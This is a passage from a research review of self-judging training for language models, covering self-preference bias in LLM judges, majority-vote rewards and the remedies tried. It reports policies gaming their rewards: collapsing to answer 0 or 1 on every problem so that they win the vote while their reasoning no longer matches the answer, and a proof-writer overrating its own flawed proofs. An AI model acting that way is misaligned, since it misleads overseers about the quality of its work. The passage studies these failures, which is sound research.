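### Length, familiarity and recognition

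Pombal and colleagues also checked whether three properties of the text, including length, could account for the bias. When they divided each judge's own programs into four groups by length, the ratio was 0.9 for the shortest group and 5.3 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no clear trend. Mistakes may be harder to spot in longer answers, so these results don't necessarily show that judges favour length itself.

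Judges might also favour their own answers because those answers are familiar to them. Familiarity is usually measured by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. If familiarity fully explained the bias, the bias should vanish among texts of equally low perplexity. In the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.5 for code, but it was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a useful comparison.

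Whether a judge recognised its own text separated the cases best. The team asked nine open models whether they had written each text. For code, the ratio was 1.9 for a judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.7 for those it did not. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. This agrees with the 2024 findings, but it is only a correlation. The programs a model recognises may also be the ones with its most characteristic mistakes, which it would be likely to overlook.

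### Bias shared between related models

A judge can also favour answers from other models in its family, so having a model judged by another from the same family may not reduce the bias. On HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 judge overrated its own answers by 10.9 points relative to its average leniency, and those of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models by 8.5 and 5.8 points.

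Models from different families can also be related through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, showed that judges can favour models trained on text the judges generated. Many open models learn from the outputs of a few leading ones, so a judge from another company may still share much of the policy's style.

The usual tests can also miss bias when the models being compared are related. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same public dataset and had each judge its own answers against the other's. The bias scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had fine-tuned separately. The shared data may have made the models fairer. It may also have given them similar preferences, so that each favoured the other's answers as much as its own. Comparing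 the two models can't reveal a bias that benefits both equally.

Judges from different families make some of the same mistakes too. Pombal and colleagues examined 1,850 verdicts on tests that every model's program had failed. The correct verdict was always "failed", so any agreement beyond chance must come from shared errors. Five judges from five families agreed more often than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). On IFEval, alpha was 0.31, but this was based on only 60 verdicts.

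### How a small bias compounds

When a model judges only its own answers, giving them all the same bonus would do no harm. If it adds half a point to every answer to a prompt, their ranking stays the same, and GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group average. The bias matters if it favours some of the model's own answers over others, and the recognition results suggest that it may. A judge that is more lenient with text it recognises would reward the policy for writing in its most recognisable style.

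A simple model shows how this could grow. Say that 20% of a policy's answers end with a bulleted summary, which makes them neither better nor worse, and that the judge gives these answers a small bonus b. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, one round of training multiplies the odds of a summary by

m = e^(b/β).

A share of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. If m is 1.5, the odds rise to 0.375, 0.56 and 0.84 over three rounds, and the share rises to 27%, 36% and 46%. After ten rounds the share would be about 94%. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.04 points is enough to make m about 1.5.

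A separate, frozen judge with the same preference would also bring the share to 46%. Self-judging raises the share further if the bonus grows during training, for instance because the judge comes to favour whatever the policy now writes most often. If the factors were 1.5, 2 and 2.5 in three successive rounds, the share would reach 65%.

Several things could slow or stop the growth. The calculation assumes that the KL penalty always uses the latest policy as its reference model, as happens when each round of DPO starts from the previous model. If the original model stays the reference and the bonus does not change, the ideal policy is the same in every round and the share stays at 27%. As the share rises, fewer real pairs would also differ in style, leaving fewer that can teach it. Two randomly chosen answers differ in style 32% of the time when the share is 20%, but only about 12% of the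 time when it is 94%.

Growth also stops if the summaries start making answers worse and the judge lowers its scores by as much as the bonus raises them. But the harm may be the repetition itself, which the judge would miss, as it missed the identical opening lines in the creative writing experiment.

### Loops that researchers have measured

The first evidence that the bias can grow came from self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. Xu and colleagues' *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found self-preference in many models, on tasks including translation and mathematical reasoning. Refinement made the texts more fluent and coherent, but it also strengthened the models' preference for their own outputs. This shows that repeated self-evaluation can amplify the bias within a single answer, but because the models weren't trained between rounds, it doesn't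 show that the bias accumulates in their weights.

The evidence from training is indirect. The rising scores in the meta-rewarding experiment could reflect self-preference, better answers or leniency, but the judge's closer agreement with GPT-4 by the end is hard to reconcile with a rapidly growing bias. The longer answers in the original self-rewarding experiment are consistent with the compounding model, but also with any judge that favours longer answers.

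None of these training experiments measured how self-preference changed from one round to the next. Doing so would require each new version of the model to judge its own answers against equally good ones from other models, or against criteria that a program can check. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make training level off and deteriorate sooner, but they leave testing this to future work.

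In a hiring experiment, Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had language models produce new versions. Even with controls for content quality, the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. Xu and colleagues suggest that the favoured style could become entrenched over repeated hiring cycles if applicants adopted it, but they did not measure this.

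### Repeated training without a judge

A model can also drift when it trains on its own text without any selection. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied how this affects gender bias. They first trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them for five rounds. In one version, every new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human-written one. In another, the prompt contained three human-written examples.

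With human openings, a general score for social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. The gap in how well the model identified professions from men's and women's biographies rose from 13.2 to 19.4. With three examples, the social bias score rose less, to 0.71, and the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. A third measure, the preference for stereotyped sentences, hardly changed overall in either version. The increase in bias is therefore less consistent than Proskurina and colleagues suggest.

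They also conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round with human openings supports this: the social bias score rose to 0.65 while MMLU accuracy barely moved from 42.1%. But in the first round of the other version, MMLU accuracy fell by 1.6 points and the social bias score did not change. By the fifth round, accuracy had fallen to 32.1% with human openings and to 24.6% in the other version, which is no better than guessing.

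Perplexity on the training text fell throughout, but the model was training on its own increasingly predictable writing, so lower perplexity did not mean a better model.

This drift has a different cause from the compounding of a judge's bias, because the model learns from everything it writes. Self-rewarding training could suffer from both. An experiment to tell them apart would need a comparison run in which the model trains for the same number of rounds on answers picked at random.

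### Reducing self-preference

The simplest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its content. They also tried a majority vote between the main judge and smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. Across the models they tested, these measures reduced the preference for a model's own résumés over human-written ones by 17% to 63%. However, a vote requires several judges, and small models may judge poorly.

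Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Much of that average came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the bias of the other three fell by less than a fifth on average. The method takes more computation for each verdict. Just asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

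Rewriting the answers in a common style removes some of the cues that a judge might recognise. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" style, the bias score of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But the judge then assesses DeepSeek's prose instead of the policy's, which doesn't help train the policy to write well.

Combining judges from different families reduces some biases more than others. On code, a majority vote of five judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2, and significantly reduced the ratios for three of the other four members. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues attribute part of the remaining bias to errors the judges share. They also found that dropping criteria on which judges disagree reduces self-preference, although those criteria may be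 the ones that most need a careful judge.

A more direct approach changes the judge's internal activations. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. Three uninvolved models supplied the gold judgments. The team computed a steering vector, a fixed direction to add to the activations, either by averaging the difference between biased and unbiased verdicts or by optimising the vector directly. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge with DPO. The table shows the share of verdicts each method reversed, with authorship hidden for the two steering methods.

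| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Only reversals in the first column are corrections. Those in the other two columns are new errors, which can outnumber the corrections. In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, 30 are unjustified choices of the judge's own summary, 40 are justified choices of it and 30 are correct choices of the other summary. Averaged steering would increase the judge's errors from 30 to about 43 and optimised steering to about 35, while DPO would reduce them to about 22. The steering vectors seem to make the judge less likely to choose its own summary, whether or not it is better. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge this instability, and the experiment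 covered only one small judge and one task.

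## What happens when agreement with itself is the reward

When a problem has a definite answer, a model can supply its own reward. It attempts the problem many times, and training rewards the most common final answer. This majority-vote reward needs no human labels or written verdicts from a judge, but it measures agreement rather than correctness. Training can go well for hundreds of steps and then fail completely.

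### From votes to rewards

The policy generates several solutions to the same problem. A program extracts the final answer from each and finds the most common one. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

The method relies on wrong answers varying enough that the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. Most of its solutions are wrong, but a vote among 32 of them will almost always pick the right answer.

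Majority vote rewards a wrong answer when that answer is the most common. Suppose five of eight solutions end in 12 and three end in 15, the correct answer. GRPO gives the five wrong solutions an advantage of 0.77 each and the three right ones −1.29. With the true answer as the reward, the advantages would be −0.77 and 1.29, so the vote reverses every sign. If the correct answer were 18, which no solution reached, training on true answers would change nothing because all eight rewards would be 0, but majority vote would still push the policy towards 12.

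Confidence rewards are closely related to rewards for self-agreement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested one called self-certainty, which measures the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's prediction at each token, averaged over the solution. If there were only two possible tokens, an even split would score 0, a 90-10 split 0.51 and a 99-1 split 1.61. Entropy rewards and the log-probability reward in the theory of sharpening also favour predictions concentrated on a few tokens. None of these rewards checks whether separate attempts reach the same result.

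### Early gains and sudden collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training for much longer than the usual one or few rounds of earlier work. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO on 16 problems per step and 32 solutions per problem, and compared it with the same training on true answers. They measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC).

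At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with every training set the team used. With problems from MATH and from older AIME competitions, it matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers. With DAPO, a harder collection, it did as well as training on true answers at first, but its accuracy peaked at about 75% of what true answers eventually gave.

The table shows how long each run stayed stable. The number of steps per pass follows from the batch size.

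| Training problems | Number | Steps per pass | Result of majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983 to 2023 | 919 | 57 | Kept up with true answers for ten passes |
| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | Kept up at first, collapsed after more than two passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | 1,087 | Peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed |
| Easiest third of DAPO | about 5,800 | 362 | No collapse in three passes |

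On DAPO, accuracy started to fall about halfway through the first pass, before the model had seen any problem twice. Ten passes through the AIME problems take only about 570 steps, and the DAPO run peaked after roughly as many, so the stability of the AIME run is weak evidence that those problems are safer.

The model collapsed abruptly. As accuracy on the test problems fell, the majority-vote reward jumped towards its maximum and the KL distance from the original model rose sharply. To a developer watching only the reward, these would have looked like the best results of the run. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few random tokens and the number 1.

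Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this. The simplest was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) were enough to choose a good stopping point.

They also had the original model vote once on every problem and then trained on those fixed labels. Training was stable, and the results were about as good as the best achieved with fresh votes. Fixed labels remove the incentive to give the same answer to every problem, because a policy that always answers 1 is rewarded only where the original model's majority answer was 1.

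The last method trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The team chose these problems either by how often the original model solved them or by how often its answers agreed with each other. The second way requires no true answers. Both selections prevented collapse for three passes, or about 1,090 steps, and the model did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers. The reward soon settled near 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. The team notes that the model could still collapse with longer training.

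A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, behaved similarly. It was stable on MATH and gave mixed results on AIME. It collapsed on the full DAPO dataset but not on its easiest third.

### Full reward for any answer

If the majority answer to a problem has probability p, the average reward is p. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all solutions agree, even if their answer is wrong. On an easy problem where 90% of solutions already agree, further agreement can add only 0.1. On a hard problem where only 20% give the most common answer, it can add 0.8, and the policy can gain that reward without learning to solve anything. This fits the earlier collapse on DAPO.

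The KL penalty barely discourages a model from always giving the same answer. Shafayat and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001. If the original model would answer 1 to some problem only once in a million attempts, a policy that always answers 1 has a KL distance of at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8. At that minimum, the penalty subtracts only 0.014 from the reward, compared with a possible gain of nearly 1.

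In the usual theory, which considers one problem at a time, majority-vote training, like sharpening, converges to the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) traces this theory partly to *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025).

This account doesn't predict the collapse on DAPO. If the model converged to its own most likely answer on each problem, accuracy would level off at the original model's majority-vote accuracy. Answering 1 to every problem is far less accurate, since 1 was seldom the most likely answer at the start. The collapse may happen because the model uses the same weights for all problems. When its answers to hard problems scatter, a common number such as 0 or 1 can win some votes by chance. Rewarding that number makes it slightly more likely on other problems, where it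 then wins more votes. This explanation is plausible, but nobody traced it step by step in these experiments.

Zhang and colleagues had pointed out that a model could get full reward from majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Rahman and colleagues later observed a model doing this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards, and accuracy improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose must be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Both solutions got full reward because every other solution to the same problem also ended in 0.

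So the model could still solve these problems, but its final answers no longer followed from its reasoning, since the reward depended only on the answer. The collapsed state also tends to persist, because the policy gets no learning signal when all its sampled answers receive the same reward.

The same mechanism may explain a case in which the model did not collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers, the model settled on one answer for nearly every problem and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model reaches agreement on each one separately and training then stops, whereas a large set keeps producing new disagreements. But collapse does not require a very large set. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 problems in batches of 64, and their model collapsed after about 30 passes through them.

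### Which models learn from weak rewards

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles under several kinds of weak supervision. With majority-vote rewards, only the mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved and stayed stable. With self-certainty as the reward, every model collapsed, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after about 200 steps on mathematics.

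A model that quickly gets full marks in training has probably memorised the answers, so a reward that soon stops rising is a warning sign. A run is saturated once its reward reaches 99% of the highest value it will attain. When trained on the true answers to just eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to saturate and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a standard test. Llama 3.2 3B saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

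The same difference appeared when the team replaced some correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama got worse once half were wrong, although its training reward rose almost as fast as with correct labels.

Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so lack of variety did not explain these failures. Llama's solutions were also less faithful, meaning the written reasoning more often failed to support the final answer. Variety predicted success only when the team excluded unfaithful solutions. Another language model judged faithfulness. Different judges agreed reasonably well (Cohen's kappa was 0.65 and 0.75 in two comparisons), but the measure depends on the judge's ability to follow the mathematics.

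To test whether faithfulness matters, the team fine-tuned Llama on 43,500 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, training it to produce either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Under majority-vote training, only the version that had learned from full reasoning improved. Pretraining on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics made the improvement much larger, but it did not help with majority votes when the fine-tuning left out the reasoning. These results are good evidence that preparation matters, but weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause, because training on worked solutions also teaches a model to solve problems.

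### Wrong votes that cancel out

The one-problem-at-a-time theory does not easily explain some successes either. In a 2025 experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, majority-vote training raised the average accuracy of single answers above the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. This could not happen if training only made the model converge on its original most common answer to each problem.

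The proposed explanation is that a reinforcement learning step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of problems. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm on its own problem, and the overall harm depends on whether the wrong votes across the batch push the weights in a common direction.

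If 100 errors of equal size all point the same way, they add up to 100 times one error. If their directions are unrelated, they add up to only about 10 times one error, because most of them cancel. Let R be the size of the part of the update at right angles to the true-answer update, relative to the true-answer update. Wilson and colleagues show that

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

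B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them where the majority answer is wrong. s_e is the typical size of one problem's error, and s_g is the typical size of its true-answer gradient. ρ_e is the average alignment between different problems' errors, and ρ_g is the same measure for their true-answer gradients, where 0 means no shared direction.

Suppose that 30% of majorities are wrong, the sizes are equal and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors share no direction, R is 0.48 with 16 problems per batch and 0.22 with 256, and it approaches zero as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned as the true gradients, R never drops below 0.30.

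The team measured the alignment by recording the gradient of every solution for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, the alignment of the true-answer gradients averaged about 0.02 on problems with a correct majority. The majority-vote errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as random rewards.

They then compared whole updates. Two updates from different problems differ in direction even when both use true answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, the cosine between two true-answer updates was 0.842, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It was 0.831 between two majority-vote updates and 0.834 between a majority-vote update and a true-answer update. Correcting for the variation between problems gives 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00, so the expected updates point in the same direction. The other four models gave similar results.

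The clearest test varied the pattern of reward errors while keeping their number the same. The team reversed some of the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, either at random or by a rule that penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Agreement with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
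| True answers, reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Trained reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.902 |
| Length of the solution | not applicable | −0.415 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. Random errors mainly make the update smaller. If 20% of rewards are reversed at random, the expected update is 60% as large and points in the same direction. If the same number of errors are tied to length, they almost eliminate the update, and if 31% of rewards have such errors, it points slightly in the wrong direction.

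The team also trained Qwen3-4B with majority votes as the reward and tested it on 134 difficult problems it had not trained on. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them, and after 20 training steps it was right on 13 of those. New samples alone would change the majority at about a third of that rate, so training on other problems helped correct these answers.

### Where the defence stops

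Wilson and colleagues limit their claim to single updates, and their training results show why. On MATH-500, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on true answers. But it raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for training on true answers. That gap matters in a longer run because the votes supply the labels.

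The measurements also leave out problems where every solution received the same true reward. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, this excluded 92 of 256 problems, and the reported accuracy implies that the model never solved them. They don't contribute to training on true answers, but majority voting rewards wrong answers to them. Including them raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. The estimated agreement between the expected updates was still 0.985, with an interval that includes 1, so these extra errors may also average out, but they add a lot of noise to any one batch.

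Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps of 256 problems, about 6,700 in total. The DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so the defence covers roughly the period before that run collapsed. The two experiments used different models and data, but the majority-vote policy's entropy also began to rise sharply after step 15. Over nine of the steps, errors from different steps were already slightly aligned, with a cosine of 0.03, and accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

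Majority-vote training can start with a good update and still make a model worse. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was one of the models whose majority-vote update agreed with the true-answer update at the start, but Rahman and colleagues found that its accuracy on mathematics fell under prolonged majority-vote training. Zhang and colleagues, using other training problems, report that the same model rose from 47.0% to 51.0% on MATH-500 with majority votes, nearly as much as with true answers (51.8%). Knowing which model is being trained is therefore not enough to predict whether the method will work.

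The two positions can be reconciled. Wrong votes cancel out across a batch while they favour different answers on different problems, such as 12 on one and 7 on another. Once the policy starts answering 0 on unrelated problems, the wrong votes all favour the same behaviour, and a larger batch cannot remove that error. The gradient results explain the early gains, and the same formula predicts trouble once errors are shared across problems.

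Wilson and colleagues' evidence does conflict with the remedy of fixed labels. At step 20, they relabelled the current solutions with the original model's majority answers. These labels were almost as accurate as fresh votes (33% correct, compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true-answer update, while fresh votes produced 98%. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels did about as well as fresh votes over a whole run. Both findings can be true if a model learns more slowly from fixed labels but keeps improving for longer. Wilson and colleagues did not train a model on fixed labels.

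### What separates a productive run from a collapsing one

The evidence is strongest for training length, since the collapses came after a period of improvement and could not be predicted from the reward. The safe length varied from a few hundred steps to more than 1,500, so a fixed limit would not carry over between projects.

Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse within the same computing budget for two different models. Batch size may also matter. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared direction of true-answer gradients begins to dominate at around 40 to 50 problems per batch, and Shafayat and colleagues used 16. No experiment tested whether changing the batch size delays collapse.

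A model does not always need high initial accuracy to improve. In the run by Wilson and colleagues, the model improved even though the majority was right on only about 34% of the training problems at the start. A low share of correct votes can be enough if the wrong votes are spread across different answers. Relevant pretraining probably helps by giving the model real methods to reinforce, so that giving the same answer to every problem is not the easiest way to get a reward.

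Learning requires some disagreement among a model's answers, but agreement also grows in healthy training, so a drop in diversity is easy to misread. When Wilson and colleagues trained on true answers, the average share of the most common answer rose from 38% to 55% in 26 steps. A better warning sign is the same final answer appearing on many unrelated problems, which a program can count without access to the right answers.

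### Answers that cannot be counted

Letters and stories have no final answer to extract, so a majority vote needs another way to decide whether two texts agree. Zhang and colleagues mention a method called EMPO, which groups answers by meaning and bases the reward on the groups. Its tests used mathematics, science and general knowledge questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence of how well it would work for open-ended writing.

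Agreement is worse evidence of quality in open-ended writing than in math. Correct solutions to an equation have the same result, but good condolence letters differ because they mention different memories. Suppose five of eight letters offer the usual phrases and three each recall something particular about the person. Grouping the letters by meaning and rewarding the largest group would favor the five, and training would then make the policy's letters more ordinary.

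A judge model can reward the particular letter, but its errors are often shared across prompts. A preference for length or a confident tone affects every prompt, so it does not cancel out across a batch as unrelated wrong votes do. In the gradient test, the trained reward model's updates stayed close to the true-answer direction, but the test used mathematics problems, where such preferences may happen to coincide with correct answers. Nobody has made the same measurement for open-ended writing, where there is no true-answer update to compare with.

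A developer can still check for repetition across prompts, which would have revealed the identical opening lines in the creative writing experiment.

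## What keeps self-judging training tied to outside evidence

Self-judging can draw out knowledge a model already has, but correcting a mistake the model makes every time requires information from a person, a program or another model.

### What each check can and cannot catch

| Check | What it adds | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels at the start | People's choices among early answers | Faults already present in those answers | Faults that appear during training |
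| Fresh human labels | People's choices among current answers | New faults, including changes in style | Faults that people overlook |
| Tasks with checkable answers | The right result | Confident wrong answers | Bad reasoning with a right result, and faults in other tasks |
| A separately trained judge | Preferences learned from other data | Errors peculiar to the policy | Errors that both models make |
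| Reworded questions | Whether an answer survives new wording | Misreadings of one phrasing | Mistakes that survive rewording |
| An earlier version of the model | Whether a verdict has changed | Sudden drift and near-random verdicts | Slow drift and errors as old as the model |

We can check a model's judgments without labels by rewording the question or comparing them with an earlier version's judgments. These checks show only whether the judgments are stable, not whether they are correct.

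### Rewording the question or slowing the teacher

Majority-vote training collapses when the policy learns an answer that wins the vote on every problem. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by taking the label from a source other than the policy's current answers to the same question.

In the altered-question version, the open model Qwen3-32B rewrites every problem with new wording and a new setting but the same mathematics. The policy attempts each version eight times, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. In the earlier example, 12 outvoted the correct answer, 15, by five to three. If the rewritten problem produces a majority for 15, the three correct solutions to the original now get the positive advantage. But training also rewards solutions to the rewritten problem for ending in 12. The method can't determine which majority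 is right, so when they disagree, it trains the policy toward both answers. A policy that answers 0 to every problem would still match both labels.

The slow-teacher version keeps the original question and takes the vote from a second model, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the policy's:

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · policy.

The coefficient α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run, so the teacher follows the policy fairly quickly at first and hardly at all by the end. After 320 steps, the original model still makes up about a fifth of the teacher's weights. If the policy suddenly starts answering 0 to everything, the labels do not change with it, and the policy loses reward.

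The team trained Qwen3 and Llama models with GRPO on 7,500 problems from MATH or 14,109 from DAPO. The table shows average accuracy on four math benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024.

| Model and training problems | True answers | Majority vote | Altered questions | Slow teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MATH | 60.3% | 58.6% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 58.6% | 55.7% | 57.5% | 56.2% |
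| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 39.7% | 38.8% | 40.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, DAPO | 65.0% | 57.9% | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, DAPO | 60.6% | 46.9% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DAPO | 40.7% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 39.0% |

On MATH, both versions did about as well as training with true answers. On the harder DAPO problems, the slow teacher scored 3.5 to 11.3 points above majority voting but 1.6 to 3.7 points below training with true answers. The altered questions helped less, and with the largest model they did not help.

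GSM8K scores overstate how well the label-free methods work. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 72.4% on MATH-500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, which is easier, so much of the later gain on GSM8K probably came from learning to present an answer properly. On the other three benchmarks, the DAPO-trained model averaged 57.6% with true answers, 50.4% with the slow teacher and 46.6% with majority votes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of the rewritten problems to the exchange of labels. But when they pooled the original and rewritten MATH problems and used ordinary majority voting, Qwen3 8B averaged 59.8% and Llama 40.0%. More than half of the improvement over majority voting on the original problems alone therefore came from adding the rewritten problems, which a much larger model had written.

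With altered questions, training stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO, perhaps because the DAPO problems allow less varied rewording. With the slow teacher, training was stable on both, while majority voting collapsed within the same number of steps, so the slow teacher at least delays collapse.

The DAPO runs were too short to show whether updating the teacher slowly prevents collapse. They lasted only 300 to 330 steps, about three passes through the problems. A longer run would move the teacher closer to the policy, even if the policy had got worse. After 1,000 steps on the same schedule, less than 1% of the original model would remain in the teacher's weights. A teacher that never changes avoids this risk, but its labels don't improve. Qwen3 8B averaged 58.5% after training on DAPO with a fixed teacher, compared with 61.3% with the slowly updated one.

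### Comparing rankings between rounds

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, had already used an earlier version of the model as a check, to decide how far to trust each round's preferences. Their model writes five answers to a prompt and ranks them by the implicit reward that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. The model from the previous round ranks the same answers. The consistency C is the share of answer pairs that both rankings put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The training loss is then

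C · loss(best preferred to worst) + (1 − C) · loss(worst preferred to best).

If the rankings agree on 8 of 10 pairs, C is 0.8. The loss is then lowest when the policy implies an 80% preference for the top answer, which corresponds to a reward difference of log 4, or about 1.39. Ordinary DPO's loss has no minimum at a finite difference, so training keeps widening it.

A version of Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters averaged 80.2% on five reasoning and mathematics benchmarks before self-training. Self-rewarding without the consistency term raised accuracy to 81.0% after one round, but it fell to 68.6% after five. With the consistency term, accuracy peaked at 83.7% after three rounds and was still 82.7% after five.

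The check weakens as training goes on. C rose from 0.73 in the first round to 0.92 in the second, and the loss approaches ordinary DPO as C nears 1. Some of that rise may reflect better rankings, but training a model on its own ranking also makes the next version more likely to repeat that ranking. The model's ranking accuracy never exceeded about 70%.

Outside evidence mattered more for a weaker model. Llama 2 averaged 49.4% before self-training and 50.5% after two rounds with the consistency term, but it reached 59.4% when an external reward model ranked the answers with the help of the benchmarks' training labels. Llama 3 did slightly better with the consistency term (83.4%) than with the external rankings (82.1%). Comparing two versions of a model apparently works only if the model's rankings are already reasonably good.

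### A judge of proofs and a judge of its critiques

Checking the final answer does little to verify a mathematical proof, since a proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) therefore trained a judge, called a verifier, to read whole proofs. Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists the flaws it finds and predicts the score. If it predicts s′ and the mathematician gave s, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

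This reward does not depend on the list of flaws, so a correct verdict for the wrong reason still gets the full reward. The team therefore had experts score the critiques and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on those scores. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict with an invented reason gets little reward. The meta-judge in the meta-rewarding experiment was not trained on expert labels like these.

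On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward for better critiques during training. The increase shows that the verifier learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores higher, and new expert scores would be needed to show how much the critiques improved.

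The verifier then acts as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own proof, the policy at first tended to call it correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore trained it to write a proof followed by a self-assessment, with the reward

0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_self.

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is the accuracy of the policy's predicted score multiplied by the quality of its critique. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the policy's self-assessment reports the flaw and 0 if it rates the proof as complete. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

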